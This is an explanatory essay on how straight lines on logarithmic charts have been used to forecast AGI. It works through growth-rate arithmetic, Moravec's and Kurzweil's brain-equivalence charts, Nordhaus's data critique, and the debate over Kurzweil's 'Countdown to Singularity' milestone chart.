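# Straight lines on logarithmic charts as an argument for imminent AGI

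## What does a straight line on a logarithmic chart say?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do all kinds of intellectual work about as well as people can, though some authors set the bar at a single occupation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". By AGI he meant AI that can do the job of an AI researcher or engineer.

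Many forecasts of when AGI will arrive rest on a chart of a quantity that has grown quickly. This is often compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run an AI system. The points for past years lie close to a straight line, and the forecaster extends that line a few years beyond the last point, to a level he or she associates with human ability. A line fitted to past data and extended in this way is called a trendline.

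The vertical axis of such a chart is nearly always logarithmic, so equal distances along it represent equal ratios rather than equal differences. Its natural unit is the order of magnitude (OOM), a factor of ten. Two OOMs are a factor of 100, and half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2. Long before computing, economists used this technique to chart prices and engineers used it to chart the populations of towns. Some of these early users wrote clearly about when it was useful and when it misled people.

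### One series on two charts

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and grows tenfold every year. Someone plots it on two charts, each 90 millimetres high. One chart has a linear axis from 0 to 1,000, and the other has a logarithmic axis from 1 to 1,000.

| Year | Value | Height on the linear axis | Logarithm of the value | Height on the logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.09 mm | 0 | 0 mm |
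| 1 | 10 | 0.9 mm | 1 | 30 mm |
| 2 | 100 | 9 mm | 2 | 60 mm |
| 3 | 1,000 | 90 mm | 3 | 90 mm |

On the linear chart, the first two points are almost indistinguishable from the baseline, the third is a little above it, and the fourth is at the top of the page. A reader would think that very little happened for two years and something dramatic happened in the third. The other chart is semi-log, with a linear time axis and a logarithmic vertical axis, and its four points rise in equal steps along a straight line. Brinton (1939) explains in *Graphic Presentation* that on an arithmetic scale the distance from 1 to 2 equals the distance from 2 to 3, while on a ratio (logarithmic) scale it equals the distance from 2 to 4 and from 4 to 8.

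The linear chart makes it easy to see that the quantity rose by far more in the third year (900) than in the first (9), but hard to see that it grew by the same proportion in both. The semi-log chart does the reverse.

A logarithmic axis also has no zero, which the Harvard sanitary engineer George Whipple counted as an objection to it in *Vital Statistics* (1923). Below 1 comes 0.1, then 0.01, and so on without end, so the chart maker has to choose where to put the bottom edge. The height of a point above that edge therefore means nothing by itself, and only the distances between points carry information.

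### From slope to growth rate

A straight line on a semi-log chart has the equation

log₁₀ y = a + bt

where y is the quantity, t is time in years, a fixes the starting level and b is the slope. Raising ten to the power of each side gives y = 10ᵃ × 10ᵇᵗ. When t increases by one year, y is multiplied by 10ᵇ, whatever its size at the time. This is steady exponential growth, and the slope b is simply the number of OOMs gained per year.

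The doubling time follows in one more step. If T is the time in which y doubles, then 10ᵇᵀ = 2, so bT = log₁₀ 2, which is about 0.301. Hence

T = 0.301 / b

A slope of 0.5 OOM a year, about the size often cited in discussions of AI, multiplies a quantity by 10^0.5, or about 3.2, each year. The doubling time is 0.301/0.5, or about 0.6 years, a little over seven months. In four years the quantity grows by 2 OOMs, a factor of 100. A doubling time can also be converted to a slope. A quantity that doubles every four months doubles three times a year, so it grows by a factor of eight, or about 0.9 OOM a year.

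Whipple found that the population of the United States grew by about 3 per cent a year between 1790 and 1860. That is a slope of 0.013 OOM a year and a doubling time of 23 years, so the population doubled three times in those seven decades. He suggested reading such rates off a chart by drawing a fan of slopes on a sheet of celluloid, marking each with its yearly percentage, and sliding the sheet over the plotted lines. This works because a given slope on semi-log paper means the same rate of growth anywhere on the page.

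Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition. If the compute used to train a model triples in a year, and better algorithms make each operation three times as effective, the combined gain is a factor of nine, or 0.477 + 0.477 = 0.954 OOM. Growth from separate causes can therefore be added up in OOMs, provided that the causes multiply one another and nobody counts the same gain twice. Aschenbrenner's essay depends on such additions.

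### Semi-log, log-log and log-x charts

Three kinds of chart pass under the name "logarithmic", and a straight line has a different meaning on each.

| Chart | Logarithmic axis | Equation of a straight line | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-log | vertical only | log₁₀ y = a + bt | steady exponential growth: each year multiplies y by the same factor |
| Log-log | both | log₁₀ y = a + k log₁₀ x | a power law: each doubling of x multiplies y by the same factor, 2ᵏ |
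| Log-x | horizontal only | y = a + c log₁₀ x | equal gains for equal multiplications: each tenfold increase in x adds c to y |

Semi-log charts are used to show growth over time. A log-log chart usually relates two quantities, such as an animal's size and its energy use. The slope k of a straight line on a log-log chart is the exponent of the power law y = A·xᵏ, where A is a constant. If k is 0.5, y grows only tenfold when x grows a hundredfold.

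In writing about AI, log-x charts typically show a test score against the compute or money used to achieve it. For example, a system might score 20 per cent when it spends $1 on a task, 30 per cent at $10, 40 per cent at $100 and 50 per cent at $1,000. These points form a straight rising line on a log-x chart. The first extra ten points cost $9 and the last ten cost $900, so the line shows steeply diminishing returns on each dollar even though it looks like steady progress.

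These relations can be chained, and arguments about AI progress often chain them implicitly. Showing that compute grows exponentially does not by itself show that anything else does. Suppose that compute grows by 0.5 OOM a year, which is a straight line on a semi-log chart, and that a test score gains ten points for every OOM of compute, which is a straight line on a log-x chart. The score then rises linearly, by five points a year. If the second relation is instead a power law with exponent 0.5, the result does grow exponentially, but at 0.25 OOM a year, so it takes over fourteen months to double while compute doubles in seven.

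### The ratio chart before computing

Historians of statistical graphics usually credit the English economist William Stanley Jevons with bringing the logarithmic scale into economics. The chronology in Liberty Fund's *The Writings of William Stanley Jevons* lists under June 1862 a diagram of the prices of wheat and government bonds, bankruptcies and the discount rate, month by month since 1731, and dates his pamphlet on a serious fall in the value of gold to 16 April 1863. A proportional scale suits the pamphlet's subject because, if gold loses a tenth of its value, cheap and expensive goods rise in price by the same ratio but by very different amounts.

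The American economist Irving Fisher made the fullest early case for the method in a June 1917 article on what he called the "ratio chart". Wyler (1917), in *Die statistische Verhältniskurve*, retold it for Swiss statisticians the same year. Fisher argued that readers of an ordinary linear chart, which he called a "difference chart", misjudge relative growth when they compare two stretches of one curve or two curves at different heights. An inch added to a nose takes up as much room on such a chart as an inch added to the Washington Monument. Two parallel lines seem to be growing equally fast, though the lower one is growing faster in proportion to its size. Logarithmic curves already solved this problem, but many readers did not understand them, so Fisher set out to explain the same scale without requiring them to know what a logarithm was.

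Wyler tried the method on the number of foreigners living in Switzerland from 1850 to 1910. The linear chart shows the largest increase in the last decade. The ratio chart shows that growth was slower in that decade than in 1850–1860 or 1888–1900, and that faster and slower periods alternated regularly. Both readings are correct, and which one matters depends on whether the question is about absolute numbers or rates.

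Wyler was less confident than Fisher that a general audience could understand ratio charts. The logarithmic scale shrinks absolute increases as the numbers get larger. A practised statistician corrects for this in his head, but Wyler thought a layman would find the chart unintelligible. He wanted the ordinary chart printed beside it every time. Whipple, who set Fisher's article as an exercise for his students, also recommended semi-log paper "for study rather than for display". Their caution has had little influence on the AI debate, where logarithmic charts are very often shown to a general audience with no linear version alongside.

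Wyler took from Fisher a way of comparing past growth. Engineers soon used the same chart paper to make forecasts. In his introduction to Haskell's *How to Make and Use Graphic Charts* (1919), the consulting engineer Richard T. Dana recommended charts for predicting population and other vital statistics. He wrote that a curve that fits the facts to date "can be prolonged mechanically", and he thought the result much more accurate than the usual guesswork. Whipple added a chapter on forecasting to his second edition, with semi-log paper as its main tool, but he told readers to regard the extended line "merely as a tentative estimate" and to correct it for birth and death rates, changes of industry, the growth of neighbouring areas and whatever else they knew about the place.

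### What a forecaster claims by extending the line

Anyone who extends a trendline claims that the line fits the past, that the rate of growth will persist, and that the plotted quantity represents what people care about. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a chart can provide much of the evidence for the first but little for the other two.

The fit itself deserves some suspicion. Haskell admired logarithmic paper because it turns curves of many forms into straight lines, and Dana remarked that a great many curves come out straight on one kind of ruling or another. A forecaster who tries several rulings and start dates until the points line up has learned less than one who chose the chart beforehand. The statistician Ronald Fisher (1925) wrote in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* that "diagrams prove nothing". He valued them for suggesting tests of the data, but not as a replacement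 for those tests.

Whether a straight line will continue depends on causes that the chart may not show at all. American population followed a nearly straight line on a semi-log chart for the seventy years up to 1860. Extending that line at 3 per cent a year would have predicted about 185 million Americans in 1920, but that year's census counted about 106 million. Growth had slowed to a little over 2 per cent a year after the Civil War and to about 1.4 per cent by the 1910s. The error is only a quarter of an order of magnitude on the semi-log chart, roughly 7 millimetres on the 90-millimetre drawing described above, but someone using the forecast to plan railways or schools would have overestimated the population by 79 million people.

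Local forecasts went wrong too. Whipple collected several by engineers, including one from 1865 that predicted 431,644 inhabitants for Cincinnati in 1890, when the city had 297,000. An estimate for Winnipeg was too low, and the city grew to twice the predicted size within ten years. Whipple considered these cases exceptional and most engineers' estimates good enough for practical purposes, though he thought engineers tended to guess too high.

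No exponential line can go on for ever. Whipple calculated that even at half a per cent a year, the United States would hold more than two billion people by 2520, more than the whole world held when he wrote. But knowing that a line must eventually bend is little help in predicting when, and people who try to name the date can do worse than people who just extend the line. Whipple thought growth would probably never again exceed 1.5 per cent a year, and calculated that even at that rate the country would not reach 200 million until 1962. He also reported the biologist Raymond Pearl's S-shaped curve, which levelled off at 200 million in about 2050. The United States passed 200 million in 1967 and kept growing. The constant-rate line, which Whipple regarded as an upper limit, was five years out, and Pearl's curve more than eighty.

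The remaining claim, that the plotted quantity stands for what matters, is the easiest to miss because the line would look the same if the claim were false. A city engineer in 1923 forecast population to decide how large a reservoir to build. Even with an exactly right forecast, the reservoir could be too small if each household came to use twice as much water. Population was a reasonable stand-in for demand, but somebody had to check water use per person separately, which the meters made possible.

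The gap is wider for compute. Nobody knows how to convert a number of arithmetic operations into the ability to do a researcher's job, so a forecaster who reads a date for AGI off a compute chart has to get the conversion from another source, such as an estimate of how much computation a brain performs or a comparison between AI models and schoolchildren. The slope of the line isn't evidence for either one, however well the points fit.

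## How did Moravec and Kurzweil chart computing power against brains?

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, spent years trying to make robots see, and he based his conversion between computers and brains on the eye. In the 1990s he combined it with a chart of falling computing costs to predict when a cheap machine would match a human brain. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for early systems that read printed text aloud, published a similar chart soon afterwards. Both men marked brains on a scale of computing speed. Such a mark is a human-equivalence label, which equates a machine quantity with an animal brain, a human brain or, on some later charts, a stage of schooling.

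### From the retina to the brain

The retina suited Moravec's purpose because biologists knew fairly well what it does, and programmers had written software that does something similar. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the million nerve fibres that connect the eye to the brain. Each fibre signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. So the retina's work comes to

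1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 10⁹ instructions a second

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The human brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of it does as much computing for its size, a computer needs 100 million MIPS to match it, which is 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

The weak step in Moravec's estimate is scaling up from the retina to the whole brain. He assumed that efficient programs could imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, without simulating each neuron, and that what holds for the retina holds for the parts of the brain that plan, remember and talk. His figure allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions a second, which he thought was probably too few to simulate neurons individually. He also had to choose what to scale by. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that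 in the early 1970s he had compared switching operations in brains and circuits and got 10¹². In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10¹³. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used specialized chips that did the work of a 3-million-MIPS general-purpose computer, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could use his brain for chess at one-thirtieth efficiency, and he took the close match as support for his estimate. But he had no separate measurement of that efficiency, so an estimate ten times higher would have fit the result just as well if Kasparov's efficiency were one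 three-hundredth.

The same conversion gave ratings for animals. A robot vehicle with 100 MIPS, such as Carnegie Mellon's Navlab, came out level with a housefly.

### The price of a brain

By this measure, the largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of a human brain. But they cost tens of millions of dollars, and Moravec doubted that anyone would dedicate one to work a person could do. He therefore asked when 100 million MIPS would cost about $1,000.

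In *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, Moravec (1998) plotted the MIPS that $1,000 had bought since 1900 on a semi-log chart of about 150 machines. He pointed out that the points curve upwards instead of following a straight line, which on a logarithmic axis means that the growth rate itself was rising. By his account, computers doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. At the latest rate, he wrote, computers suitable for humanlike robots would appear in the 2020s, and the full 100 million MIPS would reach home computers before 2030.

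Moravec knew that many engineers expected the trend to stop. Engineers had made the same prediction in the mid-1970s, when the smallest features on a chip approached 3 micrometres, but progress then sped up. He argued that those who wrote the warnings were busy perfecting established processes and had barely noticed the alternatives in research laboratories.

### Kurzweil's five paradigms

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted how much computing speed $1,000 bought with each of 49 calculators and computers. His series starts with the tabulating machines of the 1890 US census and continues through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Moore's law, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals, applies only to integrated circuits, which Kurzweil called the fifth paradigm.

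In Kurzweil's account, each computing paradigm follows an S-shaped curve. It improves slowly, then fast, and then levels off as engineers exhaust the method. By then they are under pressure to find another, which follows its own S-curve. When they could not shrink vacuum tubes any further, for instance, they turned to transistors. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow it. To people who say that every exponential meets a limit, he replied that the limit applies to a single technology, and that computing had already moved past four. This is a reasonable point about the past, but four replacements are a small sample and don't guarantee that the next one will arrive on time.

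Like Moravec, Kurzweil found that his points curved upwards. He said that speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He fitted the data with a "double exponential", a curve whose growth rate also grows exponentially:

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

Here S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. The formula implies a doubling time of about four years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950, 1.2 years in 2000 and eleven months in 2023.

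The appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), gives a reason for this shape. Kurzweil assumes that computing speed is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that W grows in proportion to speed multiplied by N, the resources spent on computing. Then

dW/dt = kNW

where k is a constant. If N stays fixed, W grows at a steady exponential rate. If N grows exponentially, so does the growth rate of W. Kurzweil built the model to account for a curve he had already drawn, so it is not separate evidence that the curve will continue.

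On the version of the chart that runs to 2100, he marked the levels of an insect brain, a mouse brain, a human brain and all human brains together. In 2001 he put the human brain at 100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 calculations a second, or 2 × 10¹⁶, and multiplied by ten billion people to get the figure for the human race. His model gave these dates:

| Level | Price | Year |
|---|---|---|
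| One human brain | $1,000 | 2023 |
| One human brain | one cent | 2037 |
| All human brains | $1,000 | 2049 |
| All human brains | one cent | 2059 |

Elsewhere in the essay he rounded the first date to 2020 and the third to 2050. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008) he gave 2020 and 2055. The 2005 appendix halves the brain figure to 10¹⁶ but keeps the same dates, which is consistent because the curve is so steep that a factor of two shifts them by less than a year.

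According to a note in the essay, the vertical axis changes meaning in 2000, almost exactly where the measurements stop and the forecast begins. From then on, Kurzweil counted the simpler calculations used in neural networks, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. He estimated that this brought the dates forward by about six years.

### What a factor of 100 does to the date

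Kurzweil's estimate for the brain, 10¹⁶, is 100 times Moravec's 10¹⁴, a gap of about 6.6 doublings. The higher estimate therefore delays the date when computers reach the brain's computing power by about 6.6 years if they double in power every year, and by about 13.3 years if they double every two years.

The dates also depend on the starting point. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, put the personal computers of 1997 at just over 100 MIPS, or 10⁸ instructions a second. We can suppose that such a machine cost $1,000 and that Moravec's instructions and Kurzweil's calculations are equivalent, which is generous to both. The table adds the 10¹⁹ calculations a second that Kurzweil thought necessary to simulate every neuron and connection in detail.

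| Operations a second for one brain | Doublings needed after 1997 | Crossing at one doubling a year | Crossing at one every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | 19.9 | 2017 | 2037 |
| 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil, 2005) | 26.6 | 2024 | 2050 |
| 10¹⁹ (Kurzweil, detailed simulation) | 36.5 | 2034 | 2070 |

Kurzweil argued that even an error of several orders of magnitude in the brain estimate moves the date by relatively few years. That is true if computing power doubles every year, but the growth rate matters more than the brain estimate. If computing power doubles every two years instead, Moravec's crossing comes twenty years later. That delay is three times as long as the one caused by a hundredfold error in the brain estimate with yearly doubling.

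Moravec's forecasts show the same effect. In the 1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to reach 10¹³ operations a second by 2020 or 2030. By 1998 his target was ten times the speed at a tenth of the price, but his predicted date hardly changed because computing costs had begun to fall faster.

### Did Kurzweil choose convenient points?

In Edge's *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether such trends predict anything or merely connect an arbitrary selection of dots. Kurzweil replied in *One Half of an Argument* that the exponential trends become clearer with more points. He asked whether Lanier really thought that some calculating device from 1901 offered better value than the machines of 2001.

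Nobody disputes that the rise was enormous, but the choice of machines could still affect the shape of the curve, which Kurzweil needed for his dates. He plotted a deliberate selection of machines. A speaker in STVP's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2024), a Stanford lecture transcript, describes them as the price-performance leaders of their day and says everything else on sale would fall below them. Plotting the leaders is a fair way to chart a frontier if the same rule applies in every decade.

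Moravec's chart is only partly independent confirmation of Kurzweil's, because the source list for the 2005 version of Kurzweil's chart, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, includes Moravec's own table of computers. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that the institute's researchers looked for the data behind a later edition of Kurzweil's chart and could not find them.

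The Yale economist William Nordhaus carried out a better test. In *The Progress of Computing* (2002), he wrote that Moravec's work had inspired his approach but that the data had little documentation and some errors, so he went back to original sources. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), he extended the series to 253 devices, from hand calculation in 1850 to the personal computers of 2006. He confirmed the huge overall rise, finding that the cost of a standard calculation had fallen by a factor of about seven trillion.

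Nordhaus found that performance improved by only about 3 per cent a year until the 1940s, no faster than the economy as a whole, and then much faster. His statistical test put the break at 1944, give or take a few years. Moravec had credited the machines of 1900–1940 with a thousandfold gain in speed over hand calculation, while Nordhaus found that the best machines before the war were between ten and a hundred times as fast as a person. Nordhaus warned of large errors in his early data, where estimates for one machine could differ threefold, but a threefold error is too small to account for the gap between his figures and Moravec's.

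Growth after the break was also uneven. Nordhaus's rates imply that costs halved about every 1.5 years in the decade after 1945, every 3.2 years in a slow stretch around the 1970s, and in less than a year between 1985 and 1995. He could not explain the slowdown.

A forecaster who sees one steadily steepening curve has some reason to expect it to keep steepening. But if the arrival of electronics caused a single large jump, growth before the jump is weak evidence about future growth, and the forecast depends on what happens to electronics. Kurzweil's doubling time of three years for 1910–1950 is an average over years before and after electronics arrived.

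AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* notes that the vertical scale of the main chart in an early draft of Nordhaus's study differs from Moravec's by about seven orders of magnitude, apparently because of a labelling mistake. The growth rates are unaffected, since every point shifts equally. But anyone who had marked a human brain on that axis would have misdated when the trend line crossed it by about 23 years, at one doubling a year.

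### The big freeze

One of Moravec's own charts complicates the use of computing prices to forecast AI. In *The big freeze*, Moravec (1998) plotted the power of the computers that AI researchers actually used. It stayed near 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, less than the computing power he attributed to an insect, while the power of computers in general grew a hundred thousandfold.

The computing power available to each AI program stayed roughly the same for thirty years because spending per machine fell about as fast as the price of computing. In the mid-1960s, American defence funding gave AI laboratories access to $10 million machines. They had to make do with $1 million machines by the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers by the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. After 1990 the machines could hardly get any cheaper, and the power available to a program doubled yearly, reaching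 500 MIPS by 1998.

Moravec argued that AI had disappointed people because its computers were too slow, and that it was about to improve because they were getting faster. Programs began to read print and recognise speech during the 1990s, when they got faster machines. Chess programs had kept improving throughout, and computer companies had lent their programmers the best hardware for the publicity. This is decent evidence that a shortage of computing power had held AI back.

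It also separates the price of computing from the amount that AI programs get. Someone in 1960 who correctly predicted the next thirty years of progress in general computing, and assumed that AI programs would share in it, would have overestimated the computing power of those programs in 1990 by five orders of magnitude. The chart of MIPS per $1,000 would not have shown this error, because it holds spending fixed.

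### How the hardware forecast turned out

Computing power did not keep doubling every year. *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, by the economists Diane Coyle and Lucy Hampton (2023), takes up Nordhaus's question for the new century and reports that costs continued to fall rapidly but more slowly after the mid-2010s. *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, mentions recent analyses that put the doubling time at two to three years. Its author distrusts them as a guide to the future, having added a 2023 graphics card, AMD's RX 7600, to Kurzweil's old chart and found the trend essentially unbroken.

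The card sold for $269 and performs about 21.5 trillion operations a second by AMD's rating, so $1,000 bought about 8 × 10¹³ operations a second. That is very close to Moravec's figure for the brain, and it came within the decade he named. It is less than a hundredth of the 10¹⁶ that Kurzweil had forecast for the same year. This shortfall of two orders of magnitude is easy to overlook on a chart that covers about nineteen since 1900, because it takes up only about a tenth of the height. But at a doubling time of two to three years, closing it would take 14 to 21 years, so $1,000 would not buy 10¹⁶ operations a second until between 2037 and 2044.

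Both comparisons depend on what counts as an operation. Graphics cards do the low-precision arithmetic common in neural networks faster than this rating indicates, which strengthens Kurzweil's case. Moravec counted the instructions of a general-purpose computer, and by that measure an ordinary home computer is still well short of 100 million MIPS.

Even if brain-scale hardware had arrived on time, it would have met only what Kurzweil called "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for machines to think. He wrote in Scientific American that the software mattered more. He expected researchers to get that software mainly by scanning the brain and copying its design, and to have largely mastered it by 2029. A chart of calculations per dollar contains no data on software, so it does not support this second forecast.

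Other researchers doubted that hardware was the obstacle. Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held in the 1970s that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. He joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec took nearly the opposite view, that AI improves about as fast as researchers get better machines. Computers in the 2020s hold conversations, write software and prove theorems. That progress fits Moravec's view better than McCarthy's, or that of the colleagues he described as expecting human-level machines to take centuries.

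They did not learn to do so on $1,000 machines. Moravec had also anticipated this. He expected large computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, to do the training, and manufacturers to then copy the result into any number of cheap machines. His brain figure covers only the cheap machine. He could not read off his chart how much computing the training would take or who would pay for it.

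## What does Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" chart show?

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil supported his case with a chart called "Countdown to Singularity" as well as his curve of computing power. The chart covered the history of life and technology, and he used it to show that change had been speeding up for billions of years before anyone built a computer. He used "the Singularity" to mean a transformation of human life by machines far more intelligent than people, which he expected in 2045.

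Each dot on the chart represents a major event, from the origin of life through complex cells, mammals, stone tools, farming and writing to the computer. According to the book's online source note, *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, the horizontal axis shows how many years before the present an event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed until the next event. Both axes are logarithmic. The dots lie close to a straight line, which runs from ancient events with vast gaps between them down to inventions a few decades apart.

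The line is a power law with an exponent close to 1, so the time from each event to the next is a roughly constant fraction of the time from that event to the present. If one event happened a tenth as long ago as another, the gap after it is about a tenth as long.

### Fifteen lists on one chart

Anyone who draws such a chart has to decide which events count. Jaron Lanier complained in Edge that the dots on these charts were chosen arbitrarily, for milestones as well as computers, and he showed how easy it is to make a trend this way. A pessimist could plot Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle and the failed Mars missions, and conclude that space exploration was dying out. An optimist in the 1960s could have plotted 1776, the Civil War, women's suffrage and the civil rights movement, and predicted a moral singularity in about 1969.

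Kurzweil (2006) explained in a talk that people had accused him of plotting only the points that fell on the line, so he made a companion chart from lists of key events by other authors, most of whom had no interest in acceleration. The book's version uses fifteen lists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar and timelines from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History. The dots scatter more widely than on the original chart, but they still follow a line.

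This fairly answers the accusation that Kurzweil picked the events himself, but the lists are less independent than they look. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, had assembled them for his own research, and he described their weaknesses in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012). Only twelve of the fifteen were independent. One had come to him without dates, so he supplied them, and another consisted of his own guesses. A biology professor had posted one of the timelines online as a class assignment. The fifteenth list is Modis's set of "canonical milestones", which he derived from clusters of events in the others, so the chart counts those events again.

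The logarithmic axes also make large disagreements look small. The museum's list dates the first anatomically modern humans to 15,000 years ago, while another dates them to 200,000 years ago. This thirteenfold difference takes up only about a tenth of the chart's width.

### Drum extends the line

In 2005 the blogger Kevin Drum wrote about the original chart in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity*. He agreed with Kurzweil that genuinely intelligent machines were coming, but he noticed that the chart stopped about thirty years before Kurzweil's book appeared, and he called this cheating. He extended the line to the previous month, found that major inventions should by then be arriving about a week apart, and asked why the Singularity was still forty years away.

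His figure follows from the constant fraction. If the gap after an event is about a quarter of the time since it happened, an event that happened a month ago should have had a successor within about a week. The line therefore implies about twenty inventions as important as the computer between 1975 and 2005, a dozen of them in the last three years of that period.

In an email that Drum published, Kurzweil replied that a log-log plot cannot validly be extended and that this one was only meant to show that change had accelerated in the past. A forecaster may extend a straight line if the time axis is linear and the other axis is logarithmic, he wrote, but only after checking that the technology will not reach a limit. He added that a logarithmic time axis of this kind cannot extend into the future. Kurzweil (2006) called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is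 Always Near’*.

If nobody may extend the line, the chart gives no date for the Singularity and no evidence that one is near, despite its title. The reply also doesn't answer Drum's point, because he extended the line only across thirty years that had already passed. If the line describes past acceleration, it should fit those years too, and it doesn't. Kurzweil could have answered that historians need time to recognise which inventions mattered, but while that might explain a few missing events, it would hardly explain twenty.

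The remedy he proposed, a linear time axis, does not help this chart either. On that axis, gaps that are a constant fraction of the time remaining form a curve that falls ever more steeply toward the present, not a straight line. Kurzweil pointed to another chart in his book with a linear time axis, but it plots a different quantity, how long inventions such as the telephone and television took to reach mass use.

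Kurzweil's reply does hold for his forecasts based on computing power, because they come from a chart with a linear time axis and do not depend on the list of milestones.

### Why the line points to "now"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, generalized Drum's observation in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium. He argued that a chart like this places the singularity in the present no matter when someone draws it. If Benjamin Franklin had made one in 1800, it would have shown the singularity arriving that year.

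An invented history with five events shows how this works.

| Event | Years before the present | Years to the next event |
|---|---|---|
| A | 16,000 | 8,000 |
| B | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| C | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| D | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| E | 1,000 | none yet |

Events A to D form a perfectly straight line on a log-log chart because the gap between each event and the next is half the time from that event to the present. If the line continued past E, more events would have happened 500, 250 and 125 years ago. The tenth event after E would have happened last year, the sixteenth less than a week ago, and infinitely many more would have followed before today. The gaps shrink to zero at the present because the horizontal axis measures time back from the present, not because of anything about the events themselves.

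Kelly's claim about Franklin also assumes that an earlier author would add recent events that later authors leave out, which is necessary to get a straight line. Suppose someone draws the chart 2,000 years ago, on the day of event D, from the same list. Events A, B and C are then 14,000, 6,000 and 2,000 years in the past, and the gaps after them are still 8,000, 4,000 and 2,000 years. These gaps are 57, 67 and 100 per cent of the time from each event to the day of the chart. They still get shorter, but the line bends and no longer implies an endless rush of events on that day.

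Kelly also argued that on a linear chart, an exponential curve looks nearly vertical at its right-hand end, wherever that end is. Philip Winston illustrated this by extending such a curve ten years at a time. Each time, the stretch that had looked vertical sank towards the baseline and a new vertical stretch appeared. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to see the "knee" of an exponential curve.

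Kurzweil accepted that exponential growth looks the same at every point on the curve, but replied that its consequences depend on the level reached. When the early internet grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists cared, but a doubling from 10 million to 20 million changed the world. This is a defense of forecasts about machines reaching the level of a brain, but not of the milestones chart, which has no such level marked on it.

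When Kelly republished the essay in 2026, a reader objected that abrupt changes in how a society organises itself need not depend on the rate of change. Kelly agreed and said that such a transition could come any day. His argument removes one reason to expect a great change soon, but it isn't evidence that the change is far off.

### How memory can produce the line

People tend to remember recent events in finer detail than distant ones. Suppose that equally important events have happened at a steady rate of one a century for 16,000 years, and that historians keep fewer of them the further back they look:

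| Period (years ago) | Events that happened | Events on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000–16,000 | 80 | 1 |
| 4,000–8,000 | 40 | 1 |
| 2,000–4,000 | 20 | 1 |
| 1,000–2,000 | 10 | 1 |
| 500–1,000 | 5 | 1 |

If the historians keep the oldest event of each period, they get the same five events as before and the same straight line, even though history never accelerated. More generally, suppose r events happen each year and an event a years old has a chance c/a of getting on the list. The list then contains rc/a events per year at that age, so the typical gap is a/(rc), which is proportional to a. Kelly's claim about Franklin holds for the same reason, since a list made in 1800 would have included events of the 1700s that nobody lists today.

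Modis, playing devil's advocate against his own data, suggested that fading memory could be enough to explain the whole pattern. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether people a thousand years from now will know what Facebook was.

Much of the acceleration in Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, the only dated list that covers the whole period from the Big Bang to the twentieth century, comes from his switch to smaller units of time as he approached the present. Sagan compressed the history of the universe into a single year, so that a day stands for about 41 million years and a second for about 475 years. His list has thirteen entries between 570 and 82 million years ago, with gaps of 38 to 50 million years, or about a day on his calendar. Between 4,800 and 500 years ago it has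 ten, and the gaps are 400 or 500 years, or about a second. Events don't speed up within either stretch. The gaps in the later stretch are about 80,000 times shorter than those in the earlier one, which is close to the number of seconds in a day (86,400).

Sagan had reasons for switching. Far more happened in human societies in the last five thousand years than in the five thousand before them, and few historians would deny that technology has sped up. But the chart cannot separate real acceleration from the finer detail of recent records, so the slope of its line measures neither.

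### Modis's forecasts and an independent list

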